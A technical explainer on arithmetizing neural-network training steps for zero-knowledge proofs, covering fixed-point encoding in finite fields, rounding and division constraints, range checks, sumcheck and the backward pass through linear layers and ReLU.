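# Arithmetizing backpropagation and optimizer updates in finite fields

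## What does it mean to prove a training step over a finite field?

A zero-knowledge proof of training is a cryptographic proof that a machine-learning model came from running a stated training procedure on a particular set of data. The party that trained the model (the prover) gives the proof to whoever wants to check it (the verifier), without revealing the model or the data. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues formulated the notion with disputes in mind. A lender accused of skipping fairness safeguards could show that it followed them, and a company accused of copying a rival's model could show that it trained its own.

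Most of the difficulty in proving a training step comes from the arithmetic. The proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, where every sum and product is exact. Neural networks train with floating-point numbers, whose results are rounded after almost every operation, and training also needs comparisons, divisions, square roots and exponentials. Modular arithmetic has no direct counterpart for most of these, and its division is a different operation from ordinary division. A proof of training therefore has to express each operation as equations in modular arithmetic.

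### One training step

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Each step runs the network on some examples (the forward pass) and scores the result with a loss function. It then works back from output to input to find how the loss would change with each weight (the backward pass). Last, it moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss (the optimizer update).

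The table shows one training step of a two-layer network on a single example. The input is X = (1, 2) and the target is Y = 1. The weight matrix W₁ has rows (0.5, −1) and (0.25, 0.25), and W₂ is the column (0.5, 2). The network applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between the layers. A "d" in front of a name means the gradient of the loss with respect to that quantity, ᵀ means transpose, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The learning rate η, which sets the step size, is 0.01.

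| Stage | Equation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Z₁ = XW₁ | (1, −0.5) |
| | A₁ = ReLU(Z₁) | (1, 0) |
| | Z₂ = A₁W₂ | 0.5 |
| Loss | ½(Z₂ − Y)² | 0.125 |
| Backward pass | dZ₂ = Z₂ − Y | −0.5 |
| | dW₂ = A₁ᵀdZ₂ | column (−0.5, 0) |
| | dA₁ = dZ₂W₂ᵀ | (−0.25, −1) |
| | dZ₁ = dA₁ ⊙ [1 where Z₁ > 0, otherwise 0] | (−0.25, 0) |
| | dW₁ = XᵀdZ₁ | rows (−0.25, 0) and (−0.5, 0) |
| Update | new W₂ = W₂ − η dW₂ | column (0.505, 2) |
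| | new W₁ = W₁ − η dW₁ | rows (0.5025, −1) and (0.255, 0.25) |

With a larger batch, X has one row per example and the equations keep the same form. In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) break a network of any depth into the same relations and observe that a training step is correct exactly when all of them hold. Proving the step therefore means proving every row of the table. The update here is plain gradient descent. Other optimizers also carry their own values, called the optimizer state, from one step to the next.

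### Numbers in a finite field

The finite field used here is the set of integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with addition and multiplication modulo p. A toy example might use p = 1,000,003, but real systems use far larger primes, of 128 bits in the protocol of Garg and colleagues. Even without proving, their logistic regression took about 11.5 seconds to train in the field, compared with about 1 second in ordinary 64-bit floating point.

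To put a real number x into the field, the prover uses fixed-point encoding, which means picking a scale factor S and storing the integer nearest to x times S. With S = 256, the number 0.5 becomes 128, and the smallest step the format can represent, called a unit, is 1/256. Negative numbers wrap round to the top of the range, so −0.5 becomes −128, which is 999,875 modulo p. By convention, anything above p/2 counts as negative. Addition then needs no special treatment. Adding 1 (stored as 256) to −0.5 gives 1,000,131, which reduces to 128, or 0.5.

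Products need more care because multiplying two encoded numbers also multiplies their scale factors. The product of 0.5 and 0.5 is encoded as 128 × 128 = 16,384, which represents 0.25 only at a scale of 256² = 65,536. The prover has to divide by 256 and round to return to the working scale, an operation called rescaling. Before rescaling, the product takes up more of the field and can wrap around. At the larger scale, the toy field can only represent values up to about 7.6, so 3 × 3 comes out as roughly −6.3. A real system needs a p large enough that no intermediate value in an honest computation gets near p/2.

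Rescaling requires division, but field division gives the expected quotient only when the division is exact. Every nonzero field element has an inverse, a number that gives 1 when multiplied by it. The inverse of 3 modulo 1,000,003 is 666,669, because 3 × 666,669 = 2,000,007, which is twice p plus 1. Multiplying 6 by this inverse gives 2, as expected, but multiplying 7 by it gives 666,671, whereas integer division of 7 by 3 gives 2. In fixed point, 1 divided by 3 should be 85 units, but the field inverse gives 666,754. RareSkills' tutorial *Finite Fields and Modular Arithmetic for ZK Proofs* introduces fields as a solution to binary's inability to represent 2/3 precisely. Fields solve this for algebra, but they don't help with size, because a field has no notion of one element being near another.

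A finite field also has no useful order. Counting upward from 0 eventually returns to 0, so "greater than" is only a convention for reading the residues. The test Z₁ > 0 inside ReLU is trivial for a processor, but it has no short formula using additions and multiplications modulo p.

### The parts of a proof

Constraints are the conditions that the values in a proof must satisfy. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) arranges all the values of a computation in a grid and uses three kinds of constraint: two cells are equal, some cells in a row match a line of an agreed table, or a polynomial in the row's cells equals zero. Z₂ = A₁W₂ is a polynomial constraint. An equality constraint ensures that the same A₁ is used later in dW₂ = A₁ᵀdZ₂.

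The witness is the set of private values that the prover supplies to satisfy the constraints. In training, it includes the weights, the activations (layer outputs such as A₁), the gradients, and the remainders from rounding. The public statement contains what both the prover and verifier know, such as the network's architecture and the learning rate.

The constraints must also limit the size of the witness. Suppose the prover claims to know two factors of 35 and the only constraint is x · y = 35. In the toy field, x = 3 and y = 333,346 satisfy it because their product is 1,000,038, or p + 35, even though neither number is a factor of 35. A range check prevents this by proving that a field element represents an integer within stated bounds. If x and y must both lie between 2 and 34, their product cannot reach p, and only 5 and 7 remain. One way to build the check, which Sun and colleagues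 use, is to split a number into bits. To show that v lies between 0 and 15, the prover supplies b₀, b₁, b₂ and b₃, proves b(b − 1) = 0 for each so that each is 0 or 1, and proves v = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃.

A lookup argument proves that every value in a committed list appears in a table known to both the prover and the verifier. If the table lists the integers from 0 to 15, the lookup is a range check. If each row pairs an input with its rounded exponential, the lookup can check exponentials, which polynomials express badly. For example, with a scale factor of S = 256, the row (−256, 94) represents e⁻¹ ≈ 94/256 ≈ 0.367.

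A commitment is a short value that fixes hidden data so that the prover cannot change it later. A hash of the weights together with random padding can serve as one. Sun and colleagues build on Pedersen commitments, which raise fixed public elements of a mathematical group to powers given by the data. For example, the commitment to (2, 5) is g₀² · g₁⁵ · hʳ, where the random r hides the contents. Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden vectors.

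Sumcheck is an interactive protocol that lets a verifier check a claim about a large sum without adding it up. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) illustrate it with the polynomial f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ modulo 7. Its values add up to 4 over the four inputs where each variable is 0 or 1. A dishonest prover might claim 5 instead.

1. The verifier asks for the sum with x₁ left free. The honest answer is the line 1 + 2x₁, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4 and would expose the lie. The prover sends 1 + 3x₁, whose values add up to 5.
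2. The verifier draws a random value for x₁, say 5. The prover's line gives 16, which is 2 modulo 7. The true sum of f(5, 0) and f(5, 1) is 4, so the prover now has a new false claim to defend.
3. The prover sends 5 + 6x₂, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 2 modulo 7. The verifier draws x₂ = 3, for which this line also gives 2.
4. The verifier evaluates f(5, 3) directly, gets 8, which is 1 modulo 7, and rejects.

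A false claim passes the check only if a randomly drawn value is one where a false line crosses the true one. For m variables and degree d, MIT bounds the probability of this by md/p, which is 2/7 here and close to zero with a 128-bit prime.

For a matrix product, the prover turns each matrix into a polynomial that agrees with the matrix entries wherever the variables are 0 or 1. The verifier checks the product's polynomial at one random point instead of checking every entry. The value at that point should equal a sum over the inner dimension, which the sumcheck protocol verifies in ten rounds for two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. Multiplying them directly would take about a billion multiplications. At the end, the verifier needs the value of each polynomial at a random point, and the prover supplies these values with a proof that they match the commitment.

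Proof systems use finite fields, despite their inconvenience, because they make errors easy to detect. A nonzero polynomial of low degree has few zeros, so over a large field a check at a random point almost always catches an error. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* that with approximate numbers, a nonzero polynomial can be merely small at a random point, and a dishonest prover can shrink its error a little in each round until it looks like rounding error.

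### What a proof of training asserts

Garg and colleagues give a standard form for the statement, in which the prover claims that its model matches one commitment, its dataset matches another, and running a stated algorithm on that dataset produces the model. The statement also covers the algorithm's random choices, since a trainer free to pick the seed could pick a convenient one. A commitment can fix these choices in advance, or the verifier can supply them.

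A proof of a training step needs three properties, which *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also requires of proofs about a finished model. Completeness means that an honest prover always succeeds. Soundness means that a prover with a false claim succeeds with only negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing about the witness beyond the truth of the statement.

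The claim for a single step is that, under the constraints, the weights behind the old commitment and the step's batch lead to the weights behind the new commitment. A full run is a chain of such claims. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), the prover issues a new commitment after every step, with a proof that covers the whole run up to that point.

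Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that their proof of training does not protect against poisoned data and that it discloses the architecture. It also certifies only the fixed-point training procedure. Das and colleagues observe that existing systems verify a rounded computation and give no direct guarantee about the exact real-valued result. The proof fully covers the released weights if they were trained in fixed point, but if they came from an ordinary floating-point run, it concerns a different, though perhaps very similar, model.

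A proof can also leave out the training procedure. Liang and colleagues prove only that a committed language model reaches a certain loss on text that an auditor picks after the commitment. Their proof therefore doesn't have to cover the backward pass or the optimizer, but it also doesn't show how the weights were produced.

### Why training is harder to encode than inference

Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only the forward rows of the table. The example has two matrix products in the forward pass and three more in the backward pass. A network with L layers needs L products for inference and 3L − 1 for a training step, and a training run may have many thousands of steps. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that training is stateful and often randomised.

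Training must keep values from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. In inference, A₁ can be discarded once Z₂ is computed, but training uses A₁ again to compute dW₂, and uses the sign of Z₁ to determine which entries of dA₁ pass through to dZ₁. The proof must tie each later use to the original value, or a prover could run the forward pass with one set of activations and compute gradients from another.

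Gradients also vary in size much more than activations do. If more training brings Z₂ to within 0.001 of its target, dZ₂ shrinks to a magnitude of 0.001 and every other gradient shrinks in proportion, while A₁ can stay near 1. At S = 256, a gradient of 0.001 is about a quarter of a unit and rounds to zero. In deeper networks, each additional layer multiplies the gradient by another weight matrix, which can shrink or enlarge it.

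Multiplying a gradient by the learning rate can make the update too small to encode accurately. At S = 256, a learning rate of 0.01 is 2.56 units, so the nearest encoding is 3, which is 17 percent too large. The update to the top left weight of W₁ should be 0.0025, or 0.64 of a unit, but the stored weight can only stay where it is or move by a whole unit, which is 56 percent too far. For this reason, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that the 8-bit integers and downward rounding of earlier inference proofs were too coarse for training. Sun and colleagues used a larger scale factor, 2¹⁶, which makes the same update 164 units, though the rounding problem returns once gradients are a few hundred times smaller. A larger scale factor can also slow proving. In the system of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, which rescales with lookup tables, raising the scale factor from 2¹² to 2¹⁵ increased the time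 to prove a training step on one image from 47.5 to 328.3 seconds.

Finally, rounding errors carry over from one training step to the next, because each step starts from the rounded weights that the previous step produced. Inference queries all start from the same stored weights, so a rounding error in one answer has no effect on the next. If every training update rounded downward and lost half a unit on average, 10,000 steps at S = 256 would shift a weight by almost 20, unless later gradients pushed it back. Rounding to the nearest unit causes much less drift because the errors tend to cancel, but the run still differs from the one a graphics processor would have produced. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, consider that difference acceptable for inference but not for training, where they want proof that a specific sequence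 of processor operations took place.

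## How are rounding, division and square roots written as constraints?

The prover can compute a quotient or square root outside the field, on an ordinary processor, and put the answer in the witness. The constraints then check a division with a multiplication and a bound on the remainder, and a square root with a squaring and two bounds. The multiplications are simple, but a missing or slightly loose bound can make the constraints accept a false answer.

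### Rescaling a product

The product of two encoded numbers has scale S², so it must be divided by S and rounded, a step called rescaling. Chen, Cheon and colleagues pointed out in *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation* that the proof systems of the time could verify 1.11 × 2.22 = 2.4642 but not that the product rounds to 2.46, so the number of digits grew with every multiplication. They replaced the field with the integers modulo pᵉ, where a number has e digits in base p and rescaling removes the lowest digit. They wrote this removal as a polynomial of degree less than e times p. The systems below keep the field and let the prover supply the quotient.

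To show that b is a divided by c, rounded down, the prover supplies b and a remainder r that satisfy

a = bc + r, with 0 ≤ r < c.

Only one b can satisfy the constraints. Suppose b′ and r′ also satisfy them. Subtracting one equation from the other gives (b − b′)c = r′ − r. Both remainders lie between 0 and c − 1, so their difference is strictly between −c and c, and the only multiple of c in that interval is 0. Therefore b = b′ and r = r′.

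For rounding to the nearest integer, ZkAudit, the system of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, uses

2a + c = 2cb + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

This is floor division of 2a + c by 2c, so the same argument shows that b is unique, and b = ⌊a/c + ½⌋. When the divisor is an even scale factor S, halving the equation gives a + S/2 = Sb + r, with 0 ≤ r < S. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving language-model inference, uses this form and checks it with a single lookup on a + S/2 − Sb.

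Take 1.5 × 0.3 at S = 2¹⁶ = 65,536. The encodings are 98,304 and 19,661, and their product is 1,932,754,944. Dividing by S gives exactly 29,491.5, a tie. The result depends on the rounding rule, and some rules treat the negative product differently:

| Rounding rule | 29,491.5 | −29,491.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Down (floor) | 29,491 | −29,492 |
| Toward zero | 29,491 | −29,491 |
| Nearest, ties up | 29,492 | −29,491 |
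| Nearest, ties away from zero | 29,492 | −29,492 |
| Nearest, ties to even | 29,492 | −29,492 |

The true answer, 0.45, is 29,491.2 units, so rounding down happens to come closer here. This is an accident of the encoding of 0.3, which was rounded up from 19,660.8 units.

The upper bound on r must be strict, because otherwise the prover can choose between two answers at every tie. In ZkAudit's rounded division, the honest witness for this product is b = 29,492 and r = 0. The pair b = 29,491 and r = 2c satisfies the same equation, and only the condition r < 2c rules it out. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues print a check that 2c − r is not negative, which allows r = 2c. Checking that 2c − 1 − r is not negative would exclude it. Their floor division also allows two answers whenever c divides a exactly. If remainders are spread evenly, a tie occurs about once in 65,536 products at this scale, which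 is often enough to matter in a computation with millions of rescalings.

The uniqueness argument doesn't depend on the sign of a or b, so the constraints also work for negative numbers as long as c is positive. For example, −7 = (−3) × 3 + 2, so −7 divided by 3 rounds down to −3. Only the range check on b has to change, because the largest elements of the field represent negative numbers. *NanoZK* (2026) handles this by adding a bias. To show that b lies between −2ᵏ⁻¹ and 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1, the prover adds 2ᵏ⁻¹ to b and shows that the sum lies between 0 and 2ᵏ − 1.

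Rounding ties away from zero requires an extra condition. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) allows negative remainders and, on an exact tie, requires the remainder to have the opposite sign from the number being divided. The example then has quotient 29,492 and remainder −32,768, and its negative has quotient −29,492 and remainder 32,768.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured how rounding down affects accuracy by running three versions of MobileNet, a small image classifier, on the ImageNet dataset. They used top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five highest-ranked labels.

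| MobileNet version (width multiplier, image size) | Rounding down | Rounding to nearest | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 96 pixels | 59.1% | 70.4% | 11.3 |
| 0.5, 224 pixels | 75.7% | 86.3% | 10.6 |
| 0.75, 192 pixels | 79.2% | 88.8% | 9.6 |

These figures measure the inference accuracy of finished models. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues took them as a sign that floor division would also harm fine-tuning and used rounded division in all their later experiments, so they have no training run with floor division for comparison. The main argument for rounded division in training is that floor division is biased downward, and this bias can accumulate over training steps.

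### Range checks

Every bound above needs a range check. Checking a k-bit number by splitting it into bits takes k extra witness values and k + 1 equations, so a 16-bit remainder needs 17 equations. The same check takes one lookup in a table of the integers from 0 to 65,535.

Tables become impractical for wide ranges, so many systems split a number into larger digits and look up each one. With 15-bit digits, a 60-bit number takes four lookups in a table of 32,768 entries. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to prove the training of XGBoost models, which are large collections of decision trees. Solberg instead puts every range of up to 24 bits into one table of 2²⁶ rows. Each row is labelled with its range, so any of these checks takes one lookup.

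LogUp, a lookup argument that both systems use, compares two sums of fractions at a random point Z. The first sum has a term 1/(Z − a) for every value a in the prover's list. The second has a term m/(Z − v) for every table entry v, where m is the number of times v appears in the list. For the list (1, 3, 3) and a table of 0 to 3, both sums equal 1/(Z − 1) + 2/(Z − 3). If the list also contains 7, the first sum gains a term 1/(Z − 7) that no term in the second sum can match.

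This test has a loophole in small fields. If the list contains p copies of 7, the extra terms add up to p/(Z − 7), which is zero modulo p. The number of lookups must therefore stay below p. In a 128-bit field, the number never comes near this limit, but Solberg uses a 31-bit field, and a long input to a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups. Solberg splits them into groups of at most 2³⁰ and counts each group separately.

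Finite fields have no natural order, so range checks are also used to compare numbers. *Certified but Private* (2026) proves a ≥ 0 by showing that a lies between 0 and the largest value it could take. To prove x < y, Melissaris and colleagues show that the top bit of x − y, which serves as its sign, is 1. Both numbers must have magnitude below p/4 so that their difference cannot wrap around.

The digits can wrap around if they cover more values than the field has. In the toy field with p = 1,000,003, twenty bits can represent any number up to 1,048,575. A prover could then write 5 using the bits of 5 or those of 1,000,008, which is p + 5. The second set has a top bit of 1, so 5 would pass as negative. In XGBoost training, comparisons decide which split of the data is best, and a flipped sign would let the prover use a worse one. Melissaris and colleagues choose a prime of the form 2ⁿ − 1,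 for which only zero has two sets of n bits, all zeros and all ones. They rule out all ones with two extra committed values and three multiplication checks. Where the application allows it, a simpler fix is to use few enough bits that they can only represent numbers below p.

### How a missing check admits a false quotient

The proof that b is unique assumed integer arithmetic, but the constraints hold only modulo p. In the toy field with S = 256, the product for 0.5 × 0.5 is 16,384, and the correct quotient is 64, which represents 0.25. If the constraints keep r between 0 and 255 but don't bound b, a dishonest prover can choose r = 1 and solve 256b = 16,383 in the field, which gives b = 418,034. Then 256b + r is 107,016,705, which equals 107p + 16,384, so the equation holds modulo p. The verifier would therefore accept this b, which represents about 1,633, as the result of 0.5 × 0.5.

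Each of the 256 possible remainders gives a different quotient. To exclude the false ones, the prover must show that the two sides of the equation are equal as integers, not just modulo p. This follows if a and Sb + r both have magnitude below p/2, because two such numbers cannot differ by a nonzero multiple of p. Here a range check that keeps b between −1,024 and 1,023 suffices, since the magnitude of Sb + r is then at most 256 × 1,024 = 262,144, which is below p/2.

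Solberg gives an example from a real system whose prime is p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, so 127 × 2²⁴ equals p − 1. When the prover divides by 2¹², adding 127 × 2¹² to the quotient and 1 to the remainder changes the total by exactly p, which is zero in the field. Without a bound on the quotient, a quotient that is wrong by 520,192 would pass.

### How many bits a dot product needs

Each entry of a matrix product is a dot product, and the field must be large enough to represent the whole sum. If the entries of two vectors have magnitudes below 2ᵘ and 2ᵛ, each product has magnitude below 2ᵘ⁺ᵛ, and the sum of n products has magnitude below n · 2ᵘ⁺ᵛ. The result needs u + v + log₂ n bits, rounded up, plus one for the sign.

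With S = 2¹⁶, a number with magnitude below 8 takes 19 bits. A dot product of length 1,024 then needs 19 + 19 + 10 + 1 = 49 bits, which fits in a 64-bit field but not in a 31-bit one. Without rescaling, each further layer of the same size would add 29 bits, and the fourth layer would overflow a 128-bit field.

The length n sometimes depends on the batch size rather than the width of a layer. In the backward pass, each weight's gradient is a sum over the examples in the batch, so doubling the batch size can add one bit to the size of the sum.

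Rescaling a sum of n products once is better than rescaling each product. It takes log₂ n more bits, but it needs one quotient and one remainder instead of n of each, and it introduces one rounding error instead of n.

Small fields make proving faster because each element fits in a machine word. To work in one, Solberg reduces the inputs of matrix products to 8-bit integers, so that a sum of 2¹⁵ products stays below 2²⁹. This reduces accuracy. For one 32-billion-parameter model, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3 percent higher in the integer version than in the 16-bit floating-point original. Solberg attributes about a third of the gap to the 8-bit numbers used in attention.

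A system can also split roughly the same number of bits between the whole and fractional parts differently for each operation. *NanoZK* uses 16 bits for normalised values, with 15 after the binary point. It uses 15 bits for attention scores, with 11 after the point, and 15 bits for sums of squares, with 9 after the point. The sums of squares can reach 64, but their smallest step is 64 times larger than that of the normalised values.

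### Dividing by a private value

When rescaling, everyone knows the divisor. Training also divides by values that must stay hidden, such as the sum of exponentials in a softmax or the square root in Adam's update. The constraint has the same form, but the divisor y is now part of the witness. Dividing two encoded numbers cancels their scale factors, so the prover first multiplies the numerator by S:

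xS = zy + r, with 0 ≤ r < y.

At S = 256, 1 divided by 3 becomes 65,536 = 85 × 768 + 256, so the quotient is 85 units and the remainder r is 256. A fixed table cannot list the allowed remainders because they depend on the private divisor y. The prover instead range-checks both r and y − 1 − r. If y is zero, no remainder passes both checks, so the training procedure must keep its denominators positive. XGBoost does this by adding a constant to them.

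The bound on the quotient is also harder to state because it depends on y. Melissaris and colleagues describe it as z ≤ p/y, rounded down, which is slightly too loose. In the toy field with y = 256, it allows z = 3,906. With r = 72, zy + r is then 1,000,008, which equals 5 modulo p, so 5 divided by 256 could come out as 3,906 instead of 0. Preventing this overflow requires zy + r < p, and their appendix requires bounds that do so. A simple way to meet this condition is to give z and y fixed widths that add up to fewer bits than p has.

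### Square roots

The integer square root of v is the largest integer s whose square does not exceed v. The constraints are

s² ≤ v < (s + 1)², with s ≥ 0.

Exactly one non-negative integer s satisfies s² ≤ v < (s + 1)², because consecutive squares divide the non-negative integers into non-overlapping intervals. The prover sets d = v − s² and range-checks both d and 2s − d. The second check enforces the upper bound, since (s + 1)² = s² + 2s + 1 and v < (s + 1)² is therefore equivalent to d ≤ 2s. A range check on s must also keep (s + 1)² below p. Otherwise the prover could use a square root of v in the field, which exists for about half of all field elements and is usually unrelated to the real square root.

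Taking a square root also takes the root of the scale factor S, so the prover first multiplies the encoded number by S to get v. For the square root of 2 at S = 256, v is 512 × 256 = 131,072. Since 362² is 131,044 and 363² is 131,769, the root rounds down to s = 362, which represents 1.4141. Rounding down can make s almost one unit too low. For positive v, the constraints s² − s < v ≤ s² + s give the nearest integer instead.

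Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses the integer square root for RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root of its mean square. A quotient and remainder prove the mean, the two inequalities prove the root, and adding 1 to the mean keeps the root from being zero. Rounding the root down causes a larger relative error when the root is small. Rounding 1,000.9 down to 1,000 loses less than a tenth of a percent, but rounding 1.9 down to 1 loses almost half.

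Table methods can keep the relative error nearly constant. To prove 1/√v, Solberg writes v as a power of 4 times a number between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁶, discards the remainder, and looks up the reciprocal root of that number. The square root of the power of 4 is a power of 2, so it can be applied afterwards as a shift. The error stays below one part in 20,000 for both large and small v. Scaling up a small v is a multiplication that could wrap around the field, so this method needs a separate bound on v. In Solberg's field, 130,050 × 2¹⁴ is p + 32,767, which reduces to 32,767, or almost 2 × 2¹⁴. Without the bound, the prover could therefore pass off 130,050 as a number close to 2.

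Interpolation gives more precision from a smaller table. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) stores inputs with their reciprocal square roots, and checks values between these points against straight line segments. For example, the reciprocal square roots of 1 and 1.25 are 1 and 0.8944. The line between them gives 0.9472 at 1.125, where the true value is 0.9428. Halving the spacing cuts the largest error to about a quarter. With a spacing of 1/1,024, a table of about 3,000 rows covers the inputs from 1 to 4 with an error below one ten-millionth, before rounding to fixed point.

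The integer square root needs no table and allows only one answer, but it takes several wide range checks. A table replaces those checks with a lookup and gives the reciprocal directly, which saves a division. However, the spacing of its entries limits its accuracy, and if the proof accepts any value within a tolerance, as in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the answer is no longer unique.

### Removing redundant checks

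Software that turns models into constraints usually adds every check an operation could need, even if a neighbouring operation already guarantees the same bound. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that finds and removes these redundant checks. A designer can sometimes remove them by hand. In Sable, one quotient is looked up directly in a table for an activation function. The table has no rows for inputs beyond ±2¹⁴, so the quotient needs no separate range check.

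Removing redundant checks automatically is risky because two checks can each be redundant only while the other remains. Suppose x + y = 10 and both numbers must lie between 0 and 10. Either range check follows from the equation and the other check, but removing both would allow x = −5 and y = 15. Xue and colleagues' tool first works out the bounds that the constraints imply for each value and records which constraints each bound came from. It then removes checks one at a time, and only if the remaining constraints still imply the same bound without circular reasoning. It also ignores any bound whose derivation could involve wraparound.

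Xue and colleagues tested the tool on seven kinds of neural network and two widely used compilers, ezkl and zkml. It removed 25.5 percent of constraints on average and up to 48.7 percent, while earlier optimisers removed at most 0.4 percent in a separate comparison. Proving time fell by 33.4 percent on average, but this saving was only loosely related to the share of constraints removed. For an image classifier with 25.3 million constraints, the tool removed 22.8 percent of them but cut proving time by only 4.1 percent. Proving time in these systems depends mostly on the number of columns in the grid of values and the number of separate lookup arguments, so removing a constraint helps little unless it also removes a whole column or lookup argument.

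These tests covered only inference. A training step repeats the same rescalings and divisions many more times, so it probably contains similar redundancy, but Xue and colleagues did not measure it.

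## How are gradients proved through linear layers and activation functions?

The gradients of a linear layer are matrix products, so the prover can use the same sumcheck protocol as in the forward pass. Activation functions take more work because ReLU needs a comparison, and smoother functions such as GELU have derivatives that contain exponentials.

### Linear layers

A linear layer multiplies its input A by its weights W to give Z = AW. The backward pass receives dZ from the layer above and computes two products:

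- dW = AᵀdZ, the gradient for the weights, which goes to the optimizer
- dA = dZWᵀ, the gradient for the input, which goes to the layer below

Sun and colleagues print the weight gradient as dZᵀA, which has the same entries in transposed order.

The transposes need no extra constraints. Sumcheck represents a matrix as a polynomial in which some variables select the row and others the column, so swapping the two groups transposes the matrix. For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), its polynomial is A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y, and the polynomial of Aᵀ is 1 + x + 2y.

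Suppose dZ is the column (5, 6), with polynomial 5 + x. Then dW is the column (23, 34), with polynomial 23 + 11y. After the prover has committed to all three, the check runs as follows:

1. The verifier draws a random y, say 10. The polynomial for dW gives 133, which should equal the sum of A(x, 10) · (5 + x) over x = 0 and x = 1.
2. The prover sends that product as a polynomial in x, 55 + 21x + 2x². Its values at 0 and 1 are 55 and 78, which add up to 133.
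3. The verifier draws a random x, say 7, where the prover's polynomial gives 300.
4. The prover supplies A(7, 10) = 25 and the value of dZ at 7, which is 12, with proofs that both match the commitments. The verifier confirms that 25 × 12 = 300.

The last step stops the prover from computing gradients with activations that differ from those in the forward pass. The proof of the forward product Z = AW also ends with a value of A at a random point, and the verifier checks it against the same commitment. A substitute matrix would almost certainly give a different value at that point. The same kind of check covers the weights, because W appears in both the forward product and dA.

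*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the fine-tuning of large language models partly with lookup arguments. One lookup shows that each entry of a transposed matrix equals the matching entry of the original. Another checks element-by-element products against a table of possible results, which could have up to 4.3 billion entries for two 16-bit inputs. Sumcheck can prove these products without a table, as in Sun and colleagues' system.

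Liao and colleagues prove training with LoRA, which freezes the original weights W and trains two thin matrices, U and V, whose product is added to W. If G is the gradient for W + UV, the chain rule gives dU = GVᵀ and dV = UᵀG. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a thin dimension of 16, LoRA reduces the number of trained values from 16.8 million to 131,072. The frozen weights still appear in the backward pass, because dA must pass through them to reach the trained matrices in earlier layers. Only frozen layers that come before every trained layer can skip the backward pass, and for these Waiwitlikhit and colleagues prove only the forward pass.

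A convolutional layer slides a small filter over its input, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that its backward pass is also a convolution. Take the input (1, 2, 3) and the filter (4, 5). The outputs are 1 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 14 and 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. If the outputs' gradients are (1, −1), sliding them over the input gives the filter's gradient, (1 − 2, 2 − 3) = (−1, −1). Sliding the reversed filter (5, 4) over the outputs' gradients, padded with a zero at each end, gives the input's gradient, (4, 1, −5). A sumcheck for convolutions can therefore be used to prove both the forward and backward passes. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, uses a sumcheck-based proof for gradient descent on VGG-11, a convolutional network with 10 million parameters.

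### ReLU

To pass a gradient back through ReLU, the prover multiplies each entry of dA by a mask, which is 1 if the neuron was active and 0 otherwise. Sun and colleagues' protocol for this, zkReLU, takes the mask from the bits the prover already needs for the forward pass.

Consider an example where the scale factor is S = 16 and numbers before rescaling are signed 10-bit values. One neuron has the pre-activation Z = 299 and receives the gradient dA = −75. Both numbers come from matrix products, so their scale is 16² = 256 and they represent about 1.17 and −0.29.

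1. **Split Z into bits.** The prover writes 299 as 0100101011. The top bit counts as −512 and the others as 256 down to 1, so the top bit is 1 exactly when Z is negative. Here it is 0.
2. **Rescale Z.** The top six bits, 010010, represent 18. Adding the next bit, 1, rounds 299/16 = 18.69 to the nearest integer, 19.
3. **Compute the output.** A is (1 − sign bit) × 19 = 19.
4. **Split and rescale the gradient.** The prover writes −75 as 1110110101. The top six bits represent −5 and the next bit is 0, so −75/16 = −4.69 rounds to −5.
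5. **Apply the mask.** dZ is (1 − sign bit of Z) × (−5) = −5.
6. **Prove the bits binary.** Each of the 20 bits must satisfy b(b − 1) = 0.

The activation and the gradient each have their own remainder, which is the last four bits read as a signed number. For Z, these bits are 1011, or −5, and 299 = 16 × 19 − 5. For dA, they are 0101, or 5, and −75 = 16 × (−5) + 5. Four signed bits can only represent −8 to 7, so the remainders need no further range check.

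If Z were −299, its sign bit would be 1, and both A and dZ would be zero. Without step 6, the prover could avoid this by setting the lowest "bit" to −299 and all the others to 0. The weighted sum would still be −299, but the sign bit would be 0 and the gradient would pass through a neuron that should have blocked it.

The mask depends on the sign of Z before rounding. Values of Z from −8 to 7 all round to 0, but the gradient is blocked if Z is negative, because its sign bit is 1, and passes otherwise. ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero, so either mask value is defensible there. zkReLU uses 1, whereas common training software uses 0. Exact zeros are more likely in fixed point than in floating point, so the training procedure should specify the mask value at zero.

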